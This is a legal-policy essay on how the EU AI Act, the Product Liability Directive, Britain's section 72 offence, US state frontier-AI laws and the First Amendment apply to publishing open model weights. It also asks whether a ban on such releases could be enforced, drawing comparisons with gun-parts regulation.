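Article 53(2) excuses developers of open models from the first two duties, and another provision excuses them from appointing a representative. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's structure and use, under a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute the model. The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory because, according to the European Commission's *Recital 104* page, an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data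 or how the developer complied with copyright law.

Not every open-weight model qualifies for the exemption. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that restrict use once a company has a certain number of users, so the special condition for the largest companies in Meta's licence would rule out Llama. The MIT licence on GLM-5.2 has no such condition. A developer can also lose the exemption by making money from the model, for example by charging for technical support.

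The exemption does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer can contest this presumption, and the Commission can add models below the threshold. Under *Recital 104*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, an open licence is not a sufficient reason to excuse such a model from the Act's obligations. Its developer must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

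The largest version of Llama 3.1 took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, which is above the 10^25 threshold. Mistral Large 4 is harder to place. It uses only 49 billion of its parameters for each token, which reduces the number of operations, so the usual estimate counts only those 49 billion. By that estimate, it would have reached 10^25 operations after training on about 34 trillion tokens, roughly twice as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1.

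These duties suit a closed model better than an open one. Protecting the weights from theft is pointless once they are published, and the developer cannot add a safeguard to copies that other people already have. The Act does not forbid developers to publish weights, but in practice those who do have to finish nearly all their testing and risk reduction before release.

The model rules also largely don't cover people who make a published model more dangerous. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification used more than a third of the original's training computation. Fine-tuning a large model to attack networks would take far less. Someone who did this might break other laws, but would probably have none of the original developer's duties.

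### What changed in 2026

White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amends the Act, took effect on July 27. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, says that the regulation delayed the high-risk rules by 16 months for listed uses and 12 months for AI in regulated products, but did not roll back any rules already in force.

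The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, so the exemption in Article 53(2), which does not cover models with systemic risk, remains in force. Article 25(4) is among the rules delayed from August 2026, so it should have little practical effect before December 2027.

The amendments also added two prohibited practices, which apply from December 2, 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says they concern the generation of non-consensual intimate material. The Act's older prohibitions apply to placing AI systems on the market, putting them into service or using them. If the new ones do too, someone who publishes only the weights of a model trained to make such material could cite recital 97 and make the unattractive argument that a bare model is not a system and so is not covered.

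### Compensation for defective software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive instead governs who pays after a defective product causes harm. It applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

The directive counts software as a product, whether it runs on the user's machine or in the cloud. It also counts the digital files that control machines such as 3D printers, so a file of the kind New Jersey restricts could itself be a product. A component can also be intangible, which avoids most of the argument in *Microsoft v. AT&T*. If a defective component makes a finished product defective, the component's maker can be liable alongside the product's manufacturer, but has a defence if the defect came from the design of the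 finished product.

The text does not mention model weights. Under one of its recitals, information, such as the contents of an e-book or bare source code, is not a product. But weights function as part of a running product, so a court would probably treat them as software or as an intangible component.

Free and open-source software is exempt if someone develops or supplies it outside a commercial activity. Suppose a student publishes a small model as a hobby and a company builds it into a medical device. If a defect in the model injures a patient, the company is responsible and the student is not. A business such as Mistral would find it harder to use this exemption because it sells access to the same model whose weights it publishes. It could argue that the free download is separate from the paid service, and the courts will have to decide how much that matters.

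Even without the exemption, the directive would do little about the misuse that worries critics of open weights. It compensates only individuals, so a company could not claim if an attacker shut down its network. An individual victim would have to show that the model was defective, which is difficult if it did what the attacker asked. Someone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it can become its manufacturer under the directive, so much of the responsibility for a malicious version would fall on whoever modified the model.

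### Britain's prohibited models

Under Britain's offence on models that generate sexual images of children, prosecutors do not have to show that anyone used the model or was harmed by an image. The maximum sentence under section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* is five years in prison.

Child sexual abuse images were already illegal, however people made them. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, offenders were training existing models on abuse imagery, or on the likeness of a particular child, and selling the resulting models. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes such material, had found a web page linking to models featuring 128 named victims. Without a new law, the police could act against the images but not the models. American rules on weapon parts let the authorities act early in much the same way.

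The offence did not appear to be in force by early December 2026. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* received Royal Assent on April 29, and ministers are bringing it into force in stages, according to an article by the law firm DWF. In late August, the Act's official text still marked section 72 as prospective, along with the sections creating matching offences for Scotland and Northern Ireland. Powell's *MOJ circular* reported on November 9 that four more sections had taken effect, but section 72 was not among them.

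The offence is a close real example of the law treating a model as a prohibited article, because it can apply to a weights file without any tooling. It also covers a thing adapted for "facilitating" the creation of illegal images, so a small file that changes a larger model's behaviour could be illegal by itself, even though it does nothing without that model.

### How "made or adapted" protects other models

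A developer that builds a general-purpose image model has not made it for creating illegal images, even if the model could produce them. An offender who fine-tunes a copy for that purpose has adapted it, which makes that copy illegal to possess but does not affect the lawfulness of the original.

This has much the same effect as the exemption in US law for devices that nobody designed or redesigned as weapons. But it is part of the definition of the offence, so the prosecution has to prove what the model was for. That is better for an innocent developer than having to raise an exemption at trial, which Judge Browning complained that American explosives law requires.

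The limits of the protection are unclear because the words "made or adapted" do not require the illegal use to be the model's only or main use. If somebody trained a model on both legal adult images and illegal ones, but advertised it only for the legal kind, a court would have to decide whether the model was also made to produce illegal images. The machine-gun rule's phrase "solely and exclusively" would avoid this question, but a seller could then escape the law by adding a lawful use. The factsheet's assurance that the offence will not criminalise AI developers describes the government's aim and does not appear in the Act.

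Parallel Parliament (2026), which republishes debates, shows that in March the House of Lords considered government amendments with the "made or adapted" wording. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister, called them minor drafting changes to clarify the new offences, which is slight evidence that the government did not mean them to cover ordinary developers.

Not knowing what the model was is a defence to possessing or supplying one, but not to making or adapting one. That seems fair, since people rarely train a model for this purpose by accident. There are also defences for people preventing or investigating crime, for the intelligence agencies and for Ofcom, the communications regulator.

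A website that stores users' files does not commit the offence if it did not know that a file was an illegal model and, on finding out, promptly removed the file or blocked access to it. A public library of models can therefore keep accepting uploads without examining each one first. American law on destructive devices does not need a similar rule, because few people store weapon parts for large numbers of strangers.

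### "Deployment" in three American states

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports. All three apply to "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the Illinois law largely follows the other two.

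Publishing weights counts as deployment under these laws. An Illinois Senate amendment defines "deploy" as giving outsiders access to a frontier model to use, modify, copy or combine it with other software. California's definition uses the same words, and New York revised its law to follow California's closely. An open-weight release lets people do all four. Because the definition includes combining the model with other software, releasing bare weights is deployment even if they are unfinished without software that somebody else has to supply.

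Before deploying a frontier model, the developer must publish a transparency report. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* lists the report's contents, which include the model's release date, languages, intended uses and general restrictions. The developer can put all this in the model card that usually accompanies a release. LegiScan's summary of the bill, *IL SB0315* (2026), adds that a substantially modified model needs a new report.

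Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and summarise the results for each new frontier model. In Illinois, the duty to have a plan begins in January 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Illinois is the only state that also requires these companies to hire an independent auditor every year.

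Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three definitions of catastrophic risk virtually identical. They cover a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. California's definition excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The developer of an open model therefore has to consider how its weights might contribute to harm in a system someone else builds, but is not responsible for harm that comes only from the other software.

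None of the three laws exempts open-weight models or bans their release. New York came closest to a ban. The version its legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so publishing an open model's weights could have been unlawful. The state dropped this rule when it revised the law, and the remaining duties mainly concern planning and disclosure.

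Some of those duties matter less once the weights are public. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* requires security for "unreleased model weights", so the duty ends when the developer publishes them. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that members of the public can report them too. One kind of incident is unauthorised access to, or modification of, a model's weights that results in death or injury. People who download an open model normally have permission to modify it, so this category would seldom apply. The law also counts harm from a catastrophic risk as an incident, but developers may not find out about such harm because they cannot see how people use downloaded copies. Reports from the public could be more useful here than reports from developers.

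The high threshold leaves out many open-weight models. Training the largest Llama 3.1 model took less than half of the required 10^26 operations. On the estimate used earlier, Mistral Large 4 would have needed about 340 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, more than 20 times as many as Llama 3.1 used. A model can therefore have a trillion parameters and still fall outside all three laws. A compute threshold is easy to apply before release, but it doesn't measure how well a model can hack.

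The rules are less clear for a small company that adapts a frontier model. Capitol Wolf's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* quotes a commentator named Kudon, who said that companies working from open-source models that used the same amount of computing typically fall within the Illinois definition. That would heavily burden a business that did only a little fine-tuning. By contrast, California's definition covers a developer only if that developer used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. If Illinois courts read their law the same way, the small company would have no duties under it, and neither would a criminal who fine-tunes the model for attacks.

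### The laws compared

The table considers a weights file that a developer publishes without any tooling.

| Law | Does it cover bare weights? | What is the test? | Which exemptions matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on models | Yes, if the model is general-purpose | Range of tasks, with extra duties above 10^25 training operations | Open models escape some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk |
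| EU AI Act, rules on systems | No | Whether there is a complete AI system | Suppliers of free components are exempt from Article 25(4), but suppliers of general-purpose models are not |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Probably, as software or a component | Whether a defect caused harm to a person | Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity |
| Britain's section 72, once in force | Yes | Whether someone made or adapted the model for the illegal images | No express exemption for open models, but general-purpose models fall outside the definition |
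| California's SB 53 | Yes | More than 10^26 training operations | None for open models, though the heavier duties apply only above $500 million in revenue |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes | More than 10^26 training operations | None for open models, with the same revenue limit for large developers |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Yes | More than 10^26 training operations | None for open models, though audits and risk plans apply only above $500 million in revenue |

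## Is publishing weights protected speech?

The First Amendment bars American governments from abridging the freedom of speech. It played no role in the rulings on dynamite, rifle kits or the Polymer80 pistol, because handing someone a box of parts doesn't ordinarily communicate anything. But people also publish ideas by sharing files, so a court could strike down a parts rule for restricting speech even if the rule fit model weights.

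### Permission and scrutiny

A prior restraint is a rule that requires permission before publication. Courts presume that such rules are unconstitutional when they apply to speech, because an official can stop a publication before anyone has seen it. Laws that punish people after they publish are easier to defend. A licence requirement for publishing weights is a prior restraint if publishing them is speech, but otherwise it is much like the licence requirement for gun dealers.

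How strictly judges test other restrictions on speech depends on what the law targets. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Intermediate scrutiny applies to laws that restrict expression only as a side effect. Such a law must serve a substantial interest unrelated to expression and restrict expression no more than necessary (Paradis, 2024, *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*). A law that doesn't affect speech at all usually needs only a reasonable justification.

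A court has to decide whether the First Amendment covers an activity before choosing a level of scrutiny. Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, distinguished coverage from protection. Coverage only means that the government has to justify its law, which it may well do.

### What the encryption cases settled

Daniel Bernstein developed an encryption method called Snuffle while he was a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley. Export rules required him to get the State Department's permission before sharing it. The department refused permission for both his paper about Snuffle and the method's source code, the text that programmers write and read. Bernstein sued and won, as Rozenshtein (2024) recounts in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. The trial court held that the paper and the source code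 were both speech. It also suggested that object code, the version a computer runs, was a protected language.

In 1999 the Ninth Circuit also ruled for Bernstein, but on narrower grounds. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to state ideas precisely and to check each other's work, much as economists use graphs. It expressed no opinion on object code because it had no evidence that anyone used it that way. Judge Nelson dissented, calling encryption source code "a building tool", which is close to treating code as a part.

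The Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion. According to Rozenshtein, the government settled before the rehearing and let Bernstein post his work. The opinion therefore has no legal force, although judges still cite it.

Two other appeals courts later held that code can be speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a professor wanted to post encryption source code to show how computers work. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, comparing it to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. It told the trial court to apply intermediate scrutiny. *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a program for unlocking the copy protection on DVDs. The Second Circuit held that code is speech when one programmer uses it to inform another, but not when a programmer uses it to instruct a computer. It upheld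 the ban on distributing the program because the ban targeted what the program could make a computer do.

*Junger* and *Corley* established, in their own circuits, that source code does not lose First Amendment coverage just because it also runs on a machine. But none of these cases left a binding ruling that the government could not restrict a particular piece of code, so the summary people often give, "code is speech", is too broad.

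The legal status of object code matters more for weights, since both are in a form meant for machines. Rozenshtein writes that courts have avoided treating the transmission of object code as protected expression. But according to Krause, the Second Circuit presumed in *Corley* that the First Amendment covers even object code when programmers exchange it. *Corley* is probably the most useful precedent for someone who publishes weights, though the defendant lost.

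### The litigation over gun files

Defense Distributed, which publishes files for 3D-printed guns, first sued the State Department over federal restrictions on its files. The Fifth Circuit left the restrictions in place, though a dissent relied on *Corley*, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the company's appeal (Certpool, *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Department of State, et al*). The parties then settled, according to the Richmond Journal of Law & Technology's *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), so the case produced no final ruling on whether the files were speech.

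In July 2018, New Jersey's attorney general told the company to stop publishing the files for the state's residents. The company stopped offering downloads and for a few months mailed customers USB drives and memory cards instead. That November, the state enacted its criminal law against distributing gun files. The company and the Second Amendment Foundation challenged the state's actions, and federal courts in Texas and New Jersey disagreed for years about where the case should be heard.

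On February 12, 2026, the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, ruled against the challengers, who had argued that all computer code is protected expression. Judge Krause answered that the First Amendment doesn't cover code with no expressive purpose, use or intent, because otherwise laws against distributing ransomware would be suspect too. She also rejected the comparison with music, reasoning that playing a score is always expressive, while code can make a machine do something that expresses nothing.

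In her view, whether a particular piece of code is covered depends on its technical form, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, its purpose and what it communicates. She found a closer comparison in aeronautical charts, which courts have treated as technical products, like a compass, even though they convey information.

Krause did not decide whether gun files pass this test, because the complaint didn't contain enough facts. The plaintiffs listed file formats and asserted that every file had scientific, artistic and political value, but they didn't explain what the files contained or how people used them. New Jersey's law didn't restrict some of the files, such as text files about the National Firearms Act. The trial judge had invited the plaintiffs to add details, but they had declined.

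*In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026), by the gun control group Everytown Law, presents the ruling as a victory on the constitutional question. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reported that the ruling had improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code as speech. Bloomberg Law's reading is closer to the opinion, since Krause accepted that the First Amendment can cover code and left open whether it covers the files in this case.

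In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the company's lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. They argue that Krause considered the code's function too early. Under *Junger*, function matters only once a court is deciding how much the government may restrict the code. The order matters because a plaintiff who can't show that the First Amendment covers the code loses before the government has to justify the restriction. The petition also cites a 2022 D.C. Circuit opinion that described the appeals courts as agreeing that writing and sharing code is speech, though nobody in that case disputed the point. A district judge in Florida has already followed Krause's approach.

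New Jersey at first waived its right to respond to the petition in *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), according to the Supreme Court's docket. The Court asked for a response anyway, and the state filed one on November 25. By early December the Court had not said whether it would hear the case. If it does, it might decide only the petition's first question, which is where the case belongs.

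### Weights that nobody can read

Rozenshtein argued in 2024 that there is no general right to distribute weights, and Krause's reasoning has since strengthened that position. Rozenshtein pointed out that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, whereas weights mostly control what a machine does. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow a short program, but even a skilled engineer sees only numbers in a weights file. He also considered whether weights might be protected as scientific data. He thought their main use would still count against protection, because people run weights and seldom consult them as a description of the world.

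Most of Krause's considerations would count against treating the publication of weights as protected speech. Developers usually post weights so that people can run them, and the data a computer reads from the file is not a message to anyone.

The publisher's best reply is that researchers do study weights. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, a Lawfare article by Rozenshtein and two co-authors, mentions a team of leading experts who needed months just to begin interpreting a medium-sized model. The article treats this example as proof that weights are unreadable, but the example also shows that some people examine weights to learn what is in them.

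Rozenshtein has a good answer, borrowed from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. Handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that doesn't make the padlock speech. People can learn from an object that nobody made as a message. Still, Krause asks about the particular use that a law restricts, so researchers who share a model to discuss its inner workings would have a better claim to protection than a company that publishes one for general use.

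Rozenshtein allows for exceptions. If someone published weights to protest AI regulation, the First Amendment would apply, although the government could still win under intermediate scrutiny. He also thinks people may have a right to use AI models, just as the government could not ban a video game merely because its object code is not speech. He does not think this creates a general right to weights, because most people use models through a company's service.

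Later events have weakened that last point. When Commerce's letter led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026, anyone with their own copy of the weights could have kept using the models.

### The case for treating language models as pure speech

Paradis, a lawyer who also teaches at Columbia, reaches the opposite conclusion by separating weights from the algorithms that process them. Algorithms are instructions, and courts have usually given governments some freedom to restrict instructions, such as those for making illegal drugs or evading tax. The weights of a language model are data that represent an enormous body of human writing, and developers choose what goes into that body and how much each part counts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said presenting a curated compilation of other people's speech is expressive, even when algorithms do the curating. Paradis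 therefore thinks laws aimed at the size, development or distribution of language models should face strict scrutiny.

He does not think it matters that weights are unreadable. Nobody can read the marks on a CD either, and the law still treats the music as speech. He adds that a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC, so the weights carry a point of view.

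The CD comparison is weaker than it seems because a CD player reproduces the song that the musicians recorded, while a model produces sentences that its developer has never seen. Paradis accepts that models abstract their data much more than ordinary compression does, but he finds nothing in existing law that makes this difference decisive. Krause's opinion now gives judges in the Third Circuit a reason to treat the difference as important. Defense Distributed had told her court that its files "do not self-execute" and were "mere information stores", which is similar to what Paradis says about weights, but the court did not find this sufficient.

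Paradis's argument depends on where a model's abilities come from. If they all came from a curated library, it would be natural to protect the model as we protect the library. But developers now also train models by rewarding successful attempts, as Mistral did with Large 4. A skill that a model learns by finding out which commands succeed is hard to describe as a compilation of anyone's speech. Paradis limits his claim to language models, and assumes that a protein-folding model would get only the protection that scientific data gets.

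On Paradis's view, the weights would be the best-protected part of the system, while the government could regulate running code and agent software fairly easily. People who liken weights to a receiver want the opposite, with the law regulating the weights and leaving the accessories alone.

### Reduced protection

Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein take a position between these two in their Lawfare article defending SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed. The bill would have required developers of the largest models either to certify that a model lacked certain extremely dangerous capabilities or to take precautions against misuse. The three accepted that developers probably could not take those precautions after publishing the weights, so the bill would have stopped some open releases.

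They argue that neither weights nor outputs are usually any person's expression. A chatbot may say that Paul is the best Beatle when both its developer and its user disagree. They see a general-purpose model as a tool people can use for expression, and such tools get some protection, but less than speech itself. A rule against releasing models that could help cause mass casualties would therefore face intermediate scrutiny and should survive it. They compare such a rule to a ban on open fires during a drought, which is constitutional even though it stops protesters from burning effigies.

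They would still strike down a law that forbade AI systems to criticise the government. They also think a regulator would go too far if it rejected every safety certificate without reading it, or set standards it knew nobody could meet.

The claim about outputs is the most disputed part of their argument. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) criticises a judge who was not persuaded that words strung together by a language model are speech. Even if a model's answer has no human speaker, the First Amendment also protects the reader's interest in receiving information. Salib and his co-authors acknowledge this interest but think intermediate scrutiny is enough to protect it.

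EFF, the digital-rights group that represented Bernstein, would give models more protection. It responded to the June 2026 order against Anthropic by saying that code is still speech and that people need access to good software to communicate. But it concedes that the risks of advanced AI may justify limited regulation if the rules are rational and evenhanded. EFF and the *Lawfare* article may disagree more about how dangerous models are than about whether a government could ever restrict one.

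### Part or blueprint

The kit analogy does not settle whether publishing weights is protected speech, because something can be both a part and a form of expression. Under the analogy, a law restricting weights regulates conduct if weights are like parts, or expression if they are like blueprints. The reasoning in *Microsoft v. AT&T* favours calling a downloaded copy a part, but the justices were interpreting a patent statute.

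The player-piano roll that Justice Stevens used as an example is both a component of the piano and a recording of a tune. A law could regulate such rolls as machine parts, by banning those that damage the mechanism, or as speech, by banning those that play protest songs. A court would therefore have to consider why the government wanted to restrict the weights as well as what weights are.

The kind of output the model produces would also matter. When an AI system attacks a network, much of its output is commands that agent software passes to a computer, and under *Corley* instructions to a computer are not speech. When it answers a question about explosives, the output is text for a person to read, much like a bomb manual. The free-speech objection is therefore weakest for cyberattacks, which is also where the comparison with weapon parts works best.

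### Rules that could survive either view

In October 2026, Vagle argued that any system for licensing weights should have First Amendment protections built in, because it is unclear whether weights are speech. The usual protections are clear criteria, a prompt decision, access to a court and a rule that the government must justify a refusal. Commerce's letter to Anthropic would not have met most of these requirements.

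This is sensible advice for a legislature, since a licensing system with clear criteria is better than an arbitrary one even if weights turn out not to be speech. Requiring a prompt decision is the difficult part, because testing a model for dangerous abilities takes time. If a court forces the government to decide early, a mistaken approval, unlike a mistaken refusal, cannot be reversed once people have copies.

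The table gives rough predictions for several kinds of rule. No court has applied any of them to weights.

| Rule | If weights are like parts | If weights are speech |
|---|---|---|
| Punish people who use a model to commit a crime | Safe | Safe |
| Punish anyone who gives a model to a person he knows is planning a crime | Safe | Probably safe |
| Ban possession of AI systems designed for attacks | Safe | Probably safe, if the ban depends on what the system does |
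| Require developers to publish safety plans and test results | Probably safe | Open to challenge |
| Require a licence to publish models that fail a danger test | Probably safe | A prior restraint, and doubtful even with safeguards |
| Require developers to leave certain subjects out of the training data | Probably safe | Very doubtful |
| Ban models because of the opinions they express | Unconstitutional | Unconstitutional |

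The rules nearest the top are the safest because they depend on what a person does or knows. They also resemble the parts clause as courts apply it to ordinary goods, where the owner's purpose matters. Paradis, who wants the most protection for weights, accepts that governments can regulate hazardous uses of AI systems.

The First Amendment also limits a government's power to make people speak, and Lawfare has noted that state laws requiring AI companies to disclose information may violate it, with California as an early test case. This concern applies whether or not weights are speech, because a published safety plan plainly is speech.

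Rules on training data could be the hardest for regulators to defend. Filtering dangerous biology out of the training data is one of the few safeguards that might still work after a developer publishes the weights, so a government might want to require it. But on Paradis's view, choosing the training data is the developer's editorial judgment, and a filtering law would require the developer to leave out certain writing. A rule about what the finished model can do would be easier to defend, even if developers could comply with it only by filtering the same material.

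## Could a parts rule be enforced against files that anyone can copy?

A rule on model weights could survive every court challenge and still fail because people kept copying the files. There is some evidence from gun regulation on how such rules work in practice. ATF wrote its 2022 rule on parts kits largely because of "ghost guns", which are assembled at home and have no serial number, so police usually can't trace them to a buyer.

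### What happened to ghost guns

Police departments sent ATF about 1,600 ghost guns for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021, according to figures that Justice Gorsuch cited in *VanDerStok*. The rule took effect in August 2022, but the number kept rising, reaching about 27,500 in 2023 by ATF's count. Growth slowed from an average of about 85 per cent a year between 2017 and 2021 to about 20 per cent a year between 2021 and 2023.

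We can't credit the rule with all of that. A trace follows a serial number from the maker to the dealer to the first buyer, so a police department might see little reason to submit a gun without one. If the department later starts submitting every ghost gun it finds, the count rises even if criminals are using no more of them than before. The count also lags behind sales, since a gun that police recover in 2023 may come from a kit bought in 2020. And several states passed their own ghost-gun laws in the same period. The figures show that ghost guns became a routine problem for the police, but they don't isolate the effect of the federal rule.

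The effect on kit sellers is easier to see. Polymer80, which made the kit that ATF's tester finished in 21 minutes, closed in 2024. The federal rule wasn't its only problem. Los Angeles and Baltimore had also sued the company and obtained settlements that restricted its sales. All three governments could find Polymer80 easily because it had a brand name and a warehouse.

Some makers turned to 3D printers, which need no kit. Everytown, a gun control group, counted just over 30 printed guns among those that police in about 20 cities recovered in 2020, and more than 300 in 2024. The national count of ghost guns was in the tens of thousands. Printing was still far from replacing kits by then, probably because it takes more skill and patience than finishing a ready-made frame.

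A parts rule can make guns harder to get without making them impossible to get. Weights are a less promising target, because someone who can't download a file from one site can look for another site without having to learn a new craft.

### Which gun controls have a counterpart

Gun rules depend on a few practical facts about guns and gun sellers, and each has a weaker counterpart for model weights.

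| What gun rules rely on | Nearest counterpart for weights | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed sellers, who have a business to lose | Sites that host models, and cloud companies that run them | Anyone with a copy can become a distributor |
| Serial numbers, which link a gun to its first buyer | A digital fingerprint calculated from the file | Every identical copy has the same fingerprint, and any change to the file produces a new one |
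| Background checks on buyers | Identity checks on people who download a model or rent a server | One person who passes can repost the file for everyone else |
| Physical stock, which inspectors can count and seize | Chips and servers | The same hardware runs harmless and dangerous models |

Most of these weaknesses come from copying. Unlike a dealer who sells a kit, a site that sends out a model still has it. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, describes weights as "infinitely replicable at nearly zero marginal cost" and already spread around the world. People also modify the copies. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, report that users of Hugging Face, the main public library of models, have made more than 100,000 derivatives of the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models. If a government banned one of the originals, someone would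 have to work out which of its derivatives were still dangerous.

Recall is impossible for the same reason. Each gun destroyed in a government buyback leaves one fewer in circulation, but deleting a copy of a weights file leaves the model available if another copy remains. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), Nvidia's July 24 open letter signed by companies that strongly support open weights, acknowledges that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

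The largest files are slow to copy, though. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take about two and a half days to download on a home connection of 100 megabits per second. Most people who download a file that size will get it from a well-known site, which a government can regulate.

### From monitoring to threats

In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) recommended that federal agencies collect evidence on the risks and benefits of powerful open models, including how far those models trailed closed ones. The agencies would then compare that evidence with thresholds chosen in advance and act only if the risks were serious enough.

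This advice was reasonable while the evidence was limited. But the first model to cross a threshold may already be public by the time anyone measures it, when little can still be restricted. Monitoring works much better if models are measured before release.

By the summer of 2026 Washington had turned to a voluntary safety review, which apparently left out open weights, and to threats of trade penalties against Chinese developers. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on July 16 and published the weights on July 27. In between, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of building the model by distilling Anthropic's Fable and of using export-controlled Nvidia servers accessed through Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions and of adding companies to the Entity List.

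In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, a post on the technology site Techdirt, Masnick (2026) thought the accusation was exaggerated. Several people had told him they didn't see how Moonshot could have distilled Fable 5, which had been out only briefly and was switched off for part of that time.

The administration was also divided. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that David Sacks was publicly championing open weights while other officials accused Chinese companies of copying. The newsletter Interconnects predicted that the government would ban or indefinitely delay the strongest open models, and called any such ban a big mistake. By August, when MacCarthy described the voluntary review, the government had done neither.

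A plan to penalise Chinese AI companies by putting them on the Entity List probably wouldn't have stopped Americans from getting their model weights. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reported that the plan would have effectively banned American companies from using the models without a licence. Stout rightly disagrees, because a listing restricts exports to a company, not downloads from it.

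Stout adds that a ban under the president's emergency economic powers would conflict with an exemption for informational materials, which courts used to block parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Congress could write a new law without that exemption, but that law would still have to satisfy the First Amendment.

### Three things people mean by a ban

In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a government could implement it. The answer depends on the kind of ban. A government could forbid developers to publish a model, forbid websites and cloud companies to carry it, or forbid businesses to use it. Separating these bans clarifies much of the 2026 dispute, in which people often attacked one kind while their opponents defended another.

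The July letter responded to talk of restricting Chinese models. Nvidia organised it, and its first 25 signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral and Hugging Face. They argued that open weights lower prices, free customers from dependence on one supplier, and let many researchers find and fix flaws. They also argued that if attackers have advanced AI, defenders need comparable models. They asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions", but did not say what evidence would justify one.

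Google and OpenAI signed within days. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that this left Anthropic as the only frontier lab to decline. Both sides had money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips that every additional model needs.

Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing about cyberattacks or biological weapons, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning them. He wanted tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release.

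Amodei also rejected the signatories' confidence that wide access favours defenders. He feared that in biology a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while making and distributing a defence takes years. He is right that this differs from software, where a defender can sometimes fix a flaw within hours of finding it. Neither side has shown whether wide access helps defenders or attackers more overall, and Amodei thought testing should decide the question.

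Masnick was not persuaded, and his headline accused Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good. He thinks it is nonsense to call distillation theft. He sees it as learning from other people's work, much as every AI company did when it trained its models on other people's writing. He also noted that Anthropic has never released an open-weight model.

This criticism is partly right. Amodei says that distillation lets Chinese companies build much better models than their chips would otherwise allow, so a successful crackdown on it would make some open models worse. But the testing requirement is different, because a model that passed could still be released to everyone. Amodei doesn't specify in his statement what should happen to an open model that fails.

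### Does imperfect enforcement defeat a ban?

In his Tech Policy Press article, MacCarthy calls a general ban on open models "a terrible idea", but he thinks mandatory safety reviews have no force unless the government bans models that fail them. He then addresses the standard objection, which he takes from the reporter Tony Peng, that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans.

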